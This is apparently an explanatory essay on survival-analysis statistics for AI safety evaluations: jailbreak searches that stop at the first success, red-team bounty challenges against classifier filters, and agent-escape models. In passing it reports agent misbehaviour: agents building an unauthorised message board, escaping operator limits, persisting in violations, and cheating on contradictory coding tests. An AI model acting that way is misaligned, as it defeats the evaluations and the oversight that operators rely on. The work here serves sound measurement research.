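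An evaluator can also avoid assuming a constant failure rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies agents facing a series of jailbreak strategies, each counted as one attempt. The researchers let the failure rate take any value at each attempt, separately for each harmful goal, and estimate only how much a change of language multiplies it. They still have to assume that the multiplier is the same at every attempt.

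Independence is harder to check. The evaluator can test whether runs influence each other, for example by comparing runs that could find material left by earlier agents, as in AISI's July tests, with runs that could not. But a halted run contains only one failure, at the end, so there is no pattern of failures to examine within it. If earlier attempts make a later failure more likely, the only possible sign is a failure rate that changes over the run, which independent attempts of varying difficulty could also produce.

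Halted runs cannot show whether an agent behaves differently after a failure, no matter how many there are. Suppose three agents each fail at 2% of attempts until their first failure in a run. After that, the first agent still fails at 2% of attempts, the second never fails again in that run, and the third fails at half of its remaining attempts. In the 100-run example, all three would give the evaluator the same log, with about 64 failures in 3,180 attempts. In full runs, the first agent would fail about 100 times, the second 64 and the third about 970. The third agent's behavior is plausible, given how Mythos 5 persisted in the most serious of the July runs.

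## What does an attack success rate mean when red-teamers stop at the first success?

Red-teamers usually use "attack success rate" to mean the share of harmful goals for which an attack worked at least once within a budget of attempts. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance that a single attempt works. The two numbers can differ by a factor of sixty, and stopping at the first success makes them easier to confuse because the log then contains at most one success per goal.

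A goal here is a request the model should refuse, such as one for help with fraud. The attacker sends a prompt, and a judge, often another language model, decides whether the response achieves the goal. If it doesn't, the attacker revises the prompt and tries again until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. Each goal gets its own run, and a successful attack counts as a failure by the model.

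### Success per goal and success per attempt

In the earlier example, a jailbreak works on 1% of attempts. With up to 90 attempts at each of 50 goals, the attacker would break about 30 goals in about 2,980 attempts, a success rate of 60% per goal and 1% per attempt. Raising the budget to 400 attempts per goal would increase the per-goal rate to 98% but leave the per-attempt rate at 1%.

Nguyen and colleagues showed how far the two can diverge even without a jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model. When they sent each request once, none succeeded under any of their three judging methods. They then sent each request 100 times with identical wording, and a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. A rough manual check put the share at 42%. The second result should matter more to a user who can press "retry".

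*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities. In one example, a study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For its own method, the study drew 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the best one passed. The rival used 500 steps to build its prompt but got only one response to it. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the reported gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

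They then ran their own test, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's wording more random. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the wording became more random.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that under one setting, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. A single response succeeds 20% of the time on average, and only 20 prompts ever succeed, even with 49 responses each. Under another setting, every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, so the average for a single response is the same, but practically all 100 prompts will succeed at least once in 49 responses. In the real test, greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it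 slightly above zero for others, which is enough to matter over 49 tries.

The researchers could see this only because they drew all 49 responses even when an early one succeeded. Had they stopped at the first success, they would have found the same share of broken prompts but had only a rough idea of how often each prompt worked. They note that they had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough.

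Their results suggest that a fairer baseline for any attack that gets many attempts is the unmodified prompt, sent a similar number of times. When they sent 160 unmodified prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that gave jailbreaks a similar number of attempts on that model, the best of 17 scored 88% and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but much of the success credited to the jailbreaks may have come from the number of attempts.

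### What a fallible judge does to the search

So far we have assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that the model never does anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^50, so the attacker would report breaking 39.5% of goals, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. A judge that rarely errs on individual responses can therefore be useless for deciding when to end a search.

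False alarms also hide real successes, because the search ends before they happen. Suppose an attack really works on 0.5% of attempts, the judge catches every real success, and it still flags 1% of harmless responses. With 100 goals and 50 attempts at each, we would expect these results:

| Result | Goals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reported as broken | 53 |
| Reported as broken, and really broken | 18 |
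| Would really break if false alarms didn't stop the search | 22 |

If an evaluator asked people to check the 53 reported successes, they would throw out 35. But the corrected figure of 18% would be too low, because for about four more goals a false alarm ended the search before the attack would have worked. To get the right answer, someone has to check each alarm during the search and resume the search if the alarm was false. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can divide the 18 confirmed successes by the roughly 3,540 attempts, which recovers the rate of 0.5% per attempt, provided that all the goals are equally hard.

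Missed successes distort the measured rate less, because the attacker keeps trying and may succeed again. With a true success rate of 1% per attempt and 90 attempts per goal, a judge that misses one success in ten lowers the measured success rate per goal only from 60% to 56%.

False alarms can also distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both actually fail half the time, scored by a judge model that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Repeated attempts can make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of one model's harmless responses and 1% of another's, and neither model ever fails, the measured success rates after a search with 50 attempts will be 22% and 39.5%.

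The errors can be much larger than 1% when the judge is crude. One method Nguyen and colleagues tested counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It gave attacks in less common languages a success rate of 96%, while their language-model judge gave the same attacks 2.7%. The researchers reviewed 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A search that used this method to decide when to stop would often stop at a translation instead of a successful attack.

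*Helpful to a Fault*, the study of multi-turn agents, checks its judges against human reviewers. Of the steps that its main judge marked as completed, 99% really were. That is reassuring, but it doesn't measure the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. A judge whose flags are mostly correct on a model that fails often can still raise mostly false alarms on a model that rarely fails. Evaluators therefore have more need to know how the judge treats harmless responses when the model is safer.

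### Counting how long the first success took

A per-goal success rate counts a goal achieved on the first attempt the same as one achieved on the last. *Helpful to a Fault* distinguishes between them. Its automated attacker writes a multi-step plan and pursues it for up to ten turns of conversation. The plan succeeds if the agent completes every step. If it fails, the attacker tries another, up to ten plans per goal, and moves on to the next goal after the first success.

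The researchers plot a *discovery curve*, which shows the share of goals broken within the first k plans. This share is 1 − S(k), where S(k) is the survival curve. A goal still unbroken after all ten plans is right-censored at ten. Because every unbroken goal gets all ten plans, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share broken is the number of goals broken so far divided by the total number of goals.

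They also reduce each curve to one number, the *restricted mean jailbreak discovery*, by adding up its height at every plan. Suppose two systems each lose six goals out of ten. The first loses two goals to each of the first three plans, so its curve rises to 20%, 40% and then 60%, where it stays for the other seven plans. The sum is 5.4. The second loses one goal to each plan from the fifth to the tenth, so its sum is 2.1. Both have an attack success rate of 60%, but the first is much easier to break.

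The highest possible score equals the budget, so scores from searches with different budgets are not comparable. The curve also counts each plan as one attempt, even though one may take three turns and another ten. The researchers declined to compare their success rate with a rival attack's because the two rates rely on different definitions of a jailbreak.

Discovery curves make good use of halted searches, but they can't show how many different weaknesses a goal has. Suppose the first of ten plans succeeds on two goals. The other nine plans would also have worked on the first goal, but none of them would have worked on the second. The curve records both goals as broken at plan one. If the developer blocks that plan, the second goal may be safe, while the first is still exposed to the other nine.

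A steep curve is some evidence that many plans work. If the attacker tries its plans in random order, the share of goals broken by the first plan is a fair estimate of the share of plans that work, averaged over all goals. But we can learn little about any single goal from that average. Even if ten plans work, they may all exploit one weakness that a single fix would remove.

### Hours as exposure

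Manual jailbreak attempts vary in size, so organisers often measure red-teamers' effort in hours. The best-known early example is Anthropic's test of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively participated, and none found one.

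Nobody timed the participants, so the researchers estimated their hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into blocks of equal length and counted a participant as working in any block that contained at least one query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that people may overstate their own hours, which would make the total too high.

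Each participant who found nothing is right-censored at the number of hours they worked. Suppose universal jailbreaks are found at a constant rate. If finding one took 1,000 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be about 1%. If it took 5,000 hours, the chance would be 39%. Finding none is therefore strong evidence against an average of 1,000 hours but weak evidence against an average of 5,000.

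Adding everyone's hours together also assumes that 100 people working for one hour each is equivalent to one person working for 100. The active participants averaged about 26 hours each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a later design and reported only one universal jailbreak, which took its finder 100 hours. A large group whose members each give up after a day or two might never find an attack like that.

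Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the first paper, describes a public challenge that also casts doubt on a constant rate. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get through eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If success had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four succeeding in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Participants needed time to work through the questions and learn what the filters missed, so the result would have been misleadingly good if the challenge had ended on day five.

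A chart in the post shows 339 users passing the first question, so the total number of participants seems to exclude anyone who failed it. If so, the data are truncated, which makes the participants look more successful than they were.

Cunningham and colleagues report four campaigns against successive versions of the filters. Because the campaigns differed in size, they count "high-risk vulnerabilities" relative to the number of queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

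| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate. The production version has the lowest rate, but it also had the smallest campaign. Even if it were no better than the oldest system, a campaign of that size would find one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed half of the questions and the prizes between campaigns, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

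The reported 30 hours to find the production version's one vulnerability includes only the time of the participant who succeeded. All the participants together spent about 1,736 hours to find that one vulnerability, almost 60 times as long. Calculating an average discovery time from only the successful participants repeats the mistake of leaving out the runs that never failed.

A longer search can find an attack that a shorter one missed. No participant in the two-stage campaign found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

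FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures effort in money, ranking models by what it would cost to jailbreak them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four models tested had no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The costs for those two models are right-censored, meaning they are known only to exceed that figure, so the reported spread of "over a hundredfold" between models is a minimum.

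UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. A gap that large probably reflects a real improvement, but the time to a first success is a noisy measure. If each figure came from a single search, and the chance of success per hour was constant and the same for both models, the two times would differ by a factor of forty or more about 5% of the time.

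### When a prize ends the search

The terms of a prize affect when red-teamers stop. In the first Anthropic programme, participants earned a reward for an answer once it contained half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with a stronger incentive. The results therefore show how many questions participants could get the model to answer to that standard, and may understate what they could have extracted.

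Once somebody wins a prize for the first success, other participants have less reason to continue and may stop too, even if they are close to finding a different weakness. Anthropic's public challenge offered $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI bounty, with $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards and smaller awards for partial results. The number of successful attacks in such a competition depends partly on its rules.

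Anthropic eventually paid all four people who completed its challenge, but participants could not have counted on that when deciding whether to continue. Cunningham and colleagues later changed the bounty to pay extra for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. That gives participants a reason to improve an attack that already works, though not necessarily to look for a second one.

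### When one break is enough

Red-teamers can still reasonably stop at the first success when they are deciding whether to fix something, because one confirmed break is enough for that. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism, because it aims to find examples of bad behaviour, not to measure how common they are.

In the first Anthropic programme, for example, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The filter had worked, but a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic could tell that the software needed repair without knowing how often this happened.

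Stopping also leaves more of the budget for goals that nobody has achieved yet, so red-teamers should usually stop testing each goal once an attack achieves it and continue with the rest. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A team that ended its search at the first success would have finished in about ten minutes without learning anything about the biological safeguards.

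## Why do failures seem to become rarer the longer a run lasts?

When evaluators halt each run at its first failure, the failure rate among the runs still going often falls from one attempt to the next. This can happen even if the system doesn't change, because prompts differ in how easily they make it fail, and the most dangerous prompts leave the data first. The later attempts then come mostly from prompts that were never very dangerous, which makes the system seem to become safer as the test goes on.

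### How the fragile prompts drop out

Suppose an evaluator tries each of 1,000 prompts up to ten times, stopping at the first failure. Half the prompts are fragile, and the system fails on 20% of attempts at them. The other half are robust, with a failure rate of 1%. Each half follows the constant-rate model from the earlier sections, so no prompt becomes safer or more dangerous during its run. With these invented rates, we would expect the following:

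| Attempt | Fragile prompts left | Robust prompts left | Failures at this attempt | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 105 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 400 | 495 | 85 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 205 | 480 | 46 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 67 | 457 | 18 | 0.034 |

The observed rate falls by two thirds because fragile prompts make up half of the first attempts but only about 13% of the tenth.

We can work out how fast selection lowers the rate. Let m be the average failure rate of the prompts still in the test, and v the variance of their rates. A prompt with rate θ gets through the next attempt with probability 1 − θ, so the average rate among the survivors is

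average of θ(1 − θ) ÷ average of (1 − θ) = m − v/(1 − m)

At the first attempt in the example, m is 0.105 and v is about 0.009, so the rate falls by 0.009/0.895, or about 0.01, to the 0.095 in the table. The rate falls faster when the prompts differ more.

Selection among prompts with fixed failure rates can only lower the observed rate or leave it unchanged, because a variance is never negative. If the rate clearly rises, something must have changed as the runs went on, such as the system's behaviour or the difficulty of the attempts. A falling rate is much weaker evidence of change, because selection could have produced it.

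Selection also distorts the overall failure rate. In the example, the evaluator would record about 494 failures in 7,012 attempts, or 0.07 per attempt, although the average rate across the prompts is 0.105. Dividing by exposure gave the right answer when every prompt had the same rate, but here it gives too much weight to the robust prompts, which account for 68% of the attempts because they last longer. An evaluator who wants the average across prompts can use only the first attempts, which halting never removes and which give 105 failures in 1,000.

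Converting the pooled rate to other budgets makes the error harder to spot. A constant rate of 0.07 implies that 52% of prompts would produce a failure within ten attempts, close to the true 49%. But it also implies 7% for a single attempt, when the true share is 10.5%, and 99.9% within 100 attempts, when the true share is 82%. The pooled rate therefore understates the risk at small budgets and overstates it at large ones.

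The lower rate is still a good prediction for the prompts that survive. A prompt that has got through nine attempts is probably robust, and its chance of producing a failure on the tenth is about 3.4% on average. For a new prompt, the chance is still the original 10.5%.

### Sixty prompts, up to ten attempts each

Readers can easily mistake this kind of selection for a change in the model. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, tested three small models on 60 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection: 20 about misinformation, 20 about illegal activities and 20 about other harms. Topol repeated each request word for word until the model gave harmful help or had resisted ten times. Another language model rated the answers on a five-level scale. The top two levels, which counted as jailbreaks, covered answers that supplied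 the building blocks for a harmful goal and answers that complied outright.

Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini failed on 31 of the 60 prompts, Meta's Llama 3.2 on six and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on four. Phi-3 Mini's count is far too high for chance to explain, though chance could easily explain the difference between the other two. The comparison holds even though runs halted at the first failure, because all three models faced the same prompts and the same limit.

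Topol also reports that Phi-3 Mini's failure rate fell over the ten attempts, while the other models' rates stayed roughly constant. The published survival probabilities let us reconstruct how many prompts broke early and late:

| Phi-3 Mini | Prompts | Broken in attempts 1–5 | Left after attempt 5 | Broken in attempts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 20 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| General harm | 20 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
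| Illegal activities | 20 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| All | 60 | 26 | 34 | 5 |

The first five attempts broke 43% of the prompts. If every prompt had the same constant chance of breaking on each attempt, the next five attempts would have broken about 15 of the remaining 34, but they broke only five. The table shows that misinformation prompts, by far the most fragile, made up a third of the original set but only five of the 34 survivors. If each category had kept its own rate, we would expect 11 or 12 later breaks, so differences between categories account for about a third of the shortfall. The rest could come from differences between prompts in the same category, from chance, or from a real change in the model.

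Phi-3 Mini's chance of failing on a given prompt could change between attempts only if its input included earlier attempts. Topol's protocol starts a new conversation for each prompt and ends with an instruction to repeat, without specifying whether each repetition also starts a new conversation. The paper describes its subject as "single turn attack dynamics" and justifies the repetition by noting that models' answers vary at random, which suggests that each repetition does. If so, the model received the same input every time, and apart from chance, only differences between prompts could explain the fall in the failure rate. If the attempts shared a conversation, earlier refusals in the input might have made the model more likely to refuse again.

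Topol interprets the high early rate as a "vulnerability window" in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the context during that window. But the falling rate doesn't support resets. If each attempt starts a fresh conversation, there is no context to reset, and if earlier refusals were protecting the model, a reset would remove that protection.

Topol also suggests that a model whose failure rate starts high and falls quickly may suit brief, monitored interactions. But a brief interaction includes only early attempts, when the rate is highest. Within five attempts, Phi-3 Mini failed on 43% of prompts, compared with 8% for Llama 3.2 and 3% for Qwen 3.

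The paper's median times to a jailbreak are also misleading. A survival median is the number of attempts by which half the prompts have broken. The paper reports a median of two for Llama 3.2, although 90% of the prompts survived all ten attempts. That figure appears to describe only the six prompts that broke. Phi-3 Mini's reported median is also two, but 57% of its prompts survived five attempts, so its real median is from six to ten. The reported medians make the two models look equally fragile. Llama 3.2's median of seven attempts for misinformation is based on a single prompt.

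The judge, which disagreed with human labels in 17% of 749 test cases, adds some uncertainty to all of these numbers.

### Runs in which the context builds up

The failure rate can really change during a run if the system sees what has already happened. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, the study of models under pressure to change their answers, every challenge and reply stays in the conversation. The researchers analysed 36,951 turns from nine models, keeping only conversations that began with a correct answer. They allowed up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to expertise, and counted the first wrong answer as the failure.

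They concluded that the risk of failure accelerates as the conversation goes on. Selection among conversations with fixed failure rates couldn't produce that pattern, and would tend to hide it, because the conversations most prone to failure drop out first. Unless the later challenges were harder, the risk within a typical conversation must have risen at least as fast as it did in the pooled data.

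Selection could more easily explain another of their findings. The researchers measured "drift", or how much the meaning of the user's messages changed from one to the next. An abrupt change sharply raised the risk of failure, but greater total drift over a conversation seemed to protect the model, which they took as a sign that models adapt. However, only long conversations can build up a lot of drift, and those may be the ones in which the model was hard to sway from the start.

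The researchers argue that the effect is not a statistical artefact because two kinds of survival model agree on it. But they fitted both models to the same conversations, so selection could affect both. A simple protective effect is also hard to reconcile with the earlier result that the quarter of conversations with the most drift failed soonest.

Their analysis leaves out everything after the first wrong answer, although the benchmark it uses continues past that point. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Firm or Fickle?*, putting all eight challenges to each model and scoring every reply. In an experiment that repeated the same challenge each time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 48% of conversations after the fourth challenge and 60% after the fifth. So it must have gone from a wrong answer back to a right one in a single round in at least 12% of conversations.

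*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has no data on such recoveries, because an agent's part in the episode ends the first time it claims the smaller reward. The experiment adapts the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat immediately or two if they wait. The researchers collected 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps from eight models, varying whether agents could see each other's choices, whether they had to question themselves before deciding, and what persona they had, such as a child who craves the treat.

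Across all the runs, about 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step, and the rate then averaged about 0.7% per step. The pooled data mix very different agents, so this drop doesn't show that a typical agent becomes less likely to claim after holding back at the first step. The odds of claiming were nearly nine times as high for an agent with a child persona as for one with an adult persona. When the researchers removed the personas, the early spike largely disappeared and the rate became flatter.

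We would expect this if a failure-prone minority dropped out at the start. Some personas might also create a temptation that really does fade. The researchers could investigate by examining each combination of model and conditions separately, with about 165 runs in each on average. Runs in the same combination start from the same instructions, so differences between prompts could not explain a falling rate there, although the runs might still diverge by chance after the first step.

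Two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Devstral Small, also became more likely to claim in the last few steps. Fixed differences between agents can't produce a rise, so something must have changed during those runs. The agents knew how many minutes had passed, which may have affected their choices.

The study also gives an unusually direct view of selection. For each surviving agent, the researchers tracked the share of its peers that it had seen claim. This share can only grow for any one agent, yet the average among the survivors sometimes fell. The researchers explain that this happened because agents who had seen many claims were more likely to claim too, and so leave the group.

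Selection may also affect the reasons agents gave for claiming. Impulse or craving accounted for 43% of the explanations in the first few steps but 16% in the last few. Agents with child personas gave this kind of reason more than half the time. If these agents also tended to claim early, the mix of reasons would have shifted without any agent's reasoning changing.

### Two explanations for the same log

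Suppose instead that the 1,000 prompts are identical, but the system really does become harder to break. For every prompt, the failure rate falls from 0.105 at the first attempt to 0.034 at the tenth, as in the earlier table. A halted log would look the same as before, apart from chance, and collecting more prompts wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations. With only one first failure per prompt, an evaluator has to assume something about either the prompts or the system to choose between them.

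The number of failures to expect in a full run depends on which explanation is right. A run of 10,000 attempts would produce about 1,050 failures if the prompts differ and their rates stay fixed, but about 656 if the prompts are identical and the rate falls.

Repeated failures on the same prompt can distinguish between the two explanations. If the prompts differ, one that fails on the first attempt is almost certainly fragile and has a 19% chance of failing again on the second. If the prompts are identical, the chance of failure on the second attempt is 9.5%, regardless of the first result. This comparison is clearest when each attempt starts a new conversation, because in a continuing one the first failure might make another more likely.

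An evaluator with long runs can apply this idea by running each prompt at least twice from the beginning, even if every run halts at its first failure. If the prompts that failed early the first time tend to fail early again, the prompts differ in how likely they are to fail. The evaluator can then use repeated runs of a single prompt to examine how the failure rate changes as a run goes on.

The same ambiguity arises in research on how agents handle long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that data on research-engineering tasks were fitted well by a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. Ord later abandoned this constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the failure rate falls systematically.

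*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing tasks can't separate changes in risk within a task from differences between tasks. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half of the tasks and a 0.1% chance on the other half. It would complete 74% of one-hour tasks and 59% of two-hour tasks. So 26% of runs seem to fail in the first hour and only 20% of the remaining runs in the second, although the risk never changes within any task. The paper traces this objection to work in demography from 1979, and Ord had acknowledged it in a footnote to the original article.

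### Fitting a spread of failure rates

If evaluators assume that each prompt has a fixed failure rate, they can estimate how those rates vary across prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks using a method called SABER, which is designed to predict how many prompts an attacker would break with many attempts, based on results from far fewer.

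The method assumes that the success rates of the prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β). When α is small, many prompts have rates close to zero. Each attempt without a success makes it more likely that the prompt is a hard one, which in this model has the same effect as adding 1 to β. The rate an evaluator would observe at attempt k, among prompts not yet broken, is therefore

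h(k) = α / (α + β + k − 1)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in one of their simulations. With these values, the observed rate is 9.1% at the first attempt, 3.0% at the tenth and 0.4% at the hundredth, even though no prompt's rate changes. Multiplying the chances of survival, as in the first section, shows that an attacker would break about 74% of the prompts within 100 attempts. If every prompt had the average rate of 9.1%, the attacker would break almost all of them.

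To estimate α and β, the researchers make n attempts at each prompt and count the successes, s. For given values of α and β, the probability of that count is proportional to

B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. They multiply these probabilities across all the prompts and choose the α and β that make the product as large as possible. For large budgets, the share of prompts still unbroken after K attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−α). In the version that usually works best, they start from the share unbroken after n attempts and multiply it by (n/K)^α.

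Tests of the method covered 159 HarmBench prompts, three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per prompt, the method predicted the share of prompts broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each prompt's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12 points. It treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so its predictions tend to be too low.

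As in the randomness test described earlier, the spread of rates can matter more than the average. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, an attack using generated suffixes succeeds on about 27% of single attempts by the fitted curves, compared with 15% for one that randomly scrambles the request's letters. But within 1,000 attempts, the suffix attack broke 75% of the prompts and the scrambling attack broke 93%. The suffix attack's successes were concentrated in fewer prompts, so its observed success rate would fall faster if the search stopped at the first success.

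SABER needs counts from attempts that continue after a success. The researchers made 10,000 independent attempts at each prompt and drew smaller samples from them. The method allows a different number of attempts for each prompt, so an evaluator could enter a halted search as one success in T attempts, or none in K. The formula would still be valid if each prompt's success rate were fixed. But if the prompts were identical and the model became harder to break during the run, an evaluator using the method would mistake the falling rate for differences between prompts. Halted searches also give only a rough estimate of each fragile prompt's success rate.

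Even with full counts, the beta distribution doesn't always fit. It passed the researchers' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The other three tended to have too many prompts that almost never or almost always succeeded. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a different attack and found a similar pattern. One group of prompts succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others succeeded rarely or never, and a single beta distribution couldn't represent both groups.

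A beta distribution also implies that every prompt will break eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some fraction of prompts can never break, and *Depth, Not Breadth* had to add such a group. But a prompt that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, so it will usually look unbreakable even though an attacker with enough attempts would eventually break it.

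## What if runs end for reasons other than the failure being measured?

In the examples so far, a run ended only when the system failed or used up its attempts. Real runs also end because the agent finishes the task, gives up, or is stopped by a monitor. The logs of these runs show no violation, but the agent might have committed one if it had continued. In the invented test below, the same log is compatible with a failure share of 18%, 33% or 88%, depending on what the evaluator wants to know and what they assume about the runs that a monitor stopped.

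### Censored runs and competing events

A competing event ends a run and so makes the failure being measured impossible. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a man with prostate cancer who dies of heart disease. He can never die of the cancer, so a researcher counting cancer deaths knows his final outcome. If a patient instead moves away and loses contact with the study, his outcome is censored, because he may still die of the cancer without the researcher finding out.

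The endings of an agent's run divide in a similar way:

| How the run ends | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| The agent completes the task | Competing event |
| The agent stops or asks a person for help | Competing event, if the test ends there |
| The agent uses up a fixed number of attempts | Right-censored at a point chosen in advance |
| The run reaches a time or token limit | Right-censored, at a point that may depend on the agent's behaviour |
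| A monitor or an operator ends the run | Competing event or censoring, depending on the question |
| A milder failure triggers the halting rule | Competing event or censoring, depending on the question |

A limit on time or tokens is more likely to distort the results than a limit on attempts. If an agent writes long plans when it is looking for a way around a restriction, it will reach a token limit after fewer tool calls than an agent doing routine work, so the limit will cut off the most worrying runs first. The most serious of AISI's July runs ended at a token limit.

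An agent can also decide to stop without ending the run, because the software running the test has to act on that decision. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task, but the command didn't work because of a configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times. A log of how the run ended would show no safe stop, despite these attempts.

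How to treat a run that a monitor stopped depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If they want to know what share of runs end in a violation with the monitor in place, the stop is a competing event, and the run is known to have ended without a violation. If they want to know what would happen without the monitor, the run's outcome is missing, and the stop is a form of censoring. The same choice arises when a milder failure halts the run.

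Young and colleagues warn that a question about what would happen without the competing event needs a clear account of how to remove that event. For example, nobody can say what it would take to eliminate every cause of death except prostate cancer. An evaluator can switch off a monitor, so the question makes sense when a monitor ends the run. Removing task completion is harder to imagine, because an agent that has finished its work has nothing left to do, and giving it more work would create a different test.

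### Bouke's model

Bouke treats all these endings as competing outcomes. At each attempt, a run can end because the agent completes the task, stops safely, or escapes its limits, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside what the operator allowed. A monitor can also end the run. Otherwise, the run continues to the next attempt.

Let s, g, e and d be the probabilities of these four endings at an attempt: completion, safe stop, escape and monitor stop. Their sum, r, is the chance that the run ends at that attempt for any reason. An escape at attempt 3 requires the run to get through attempts 1 and 2 without ending in any way, and then to escape. Adding up these chances gives the share of runs that escape within K attempts, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence:

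F(K) = e(1) + e(2) × (1 − r(1)) + e(3) × (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) + … up to attempt K

If the rates stay constant, this simplifies to

F(K) = (e/r) × [1 − (1 − r)^K]

With an unlimited budget, the share of runs that escape approaches e/r, the escape rate divided by the rate at which runs end for any reason. With a limited budget, the share also depends on how quickly runs end. Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to escape as to complete the task on any attempt. Within ten attempts, 9% of runs escape if each outcome has a 1% chance per attempt, and 45% escape if each has a 10% chance.

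The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. When the agent can't complete the task, s is zero, and only a safe stop or a monitor can end the run before an escape. If neither ever happens, an escape is certain eventually. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents had built an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The agents may have spent many more attempts on the tasks they couldn't finish, so this ratio doesn't show that they were more inclined to misbehave at each attempt.

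Giving an agent a legitimate way to stop can greatly reduce its measured failure rate. Bouke cites *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks with tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for human review, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Flagging may have ended runs before the agent cheated, or having the option may have made the agent less inclined to cheat. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

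### Trying and succeeding

Bouke also splits the escape rate in two:

e = a × b

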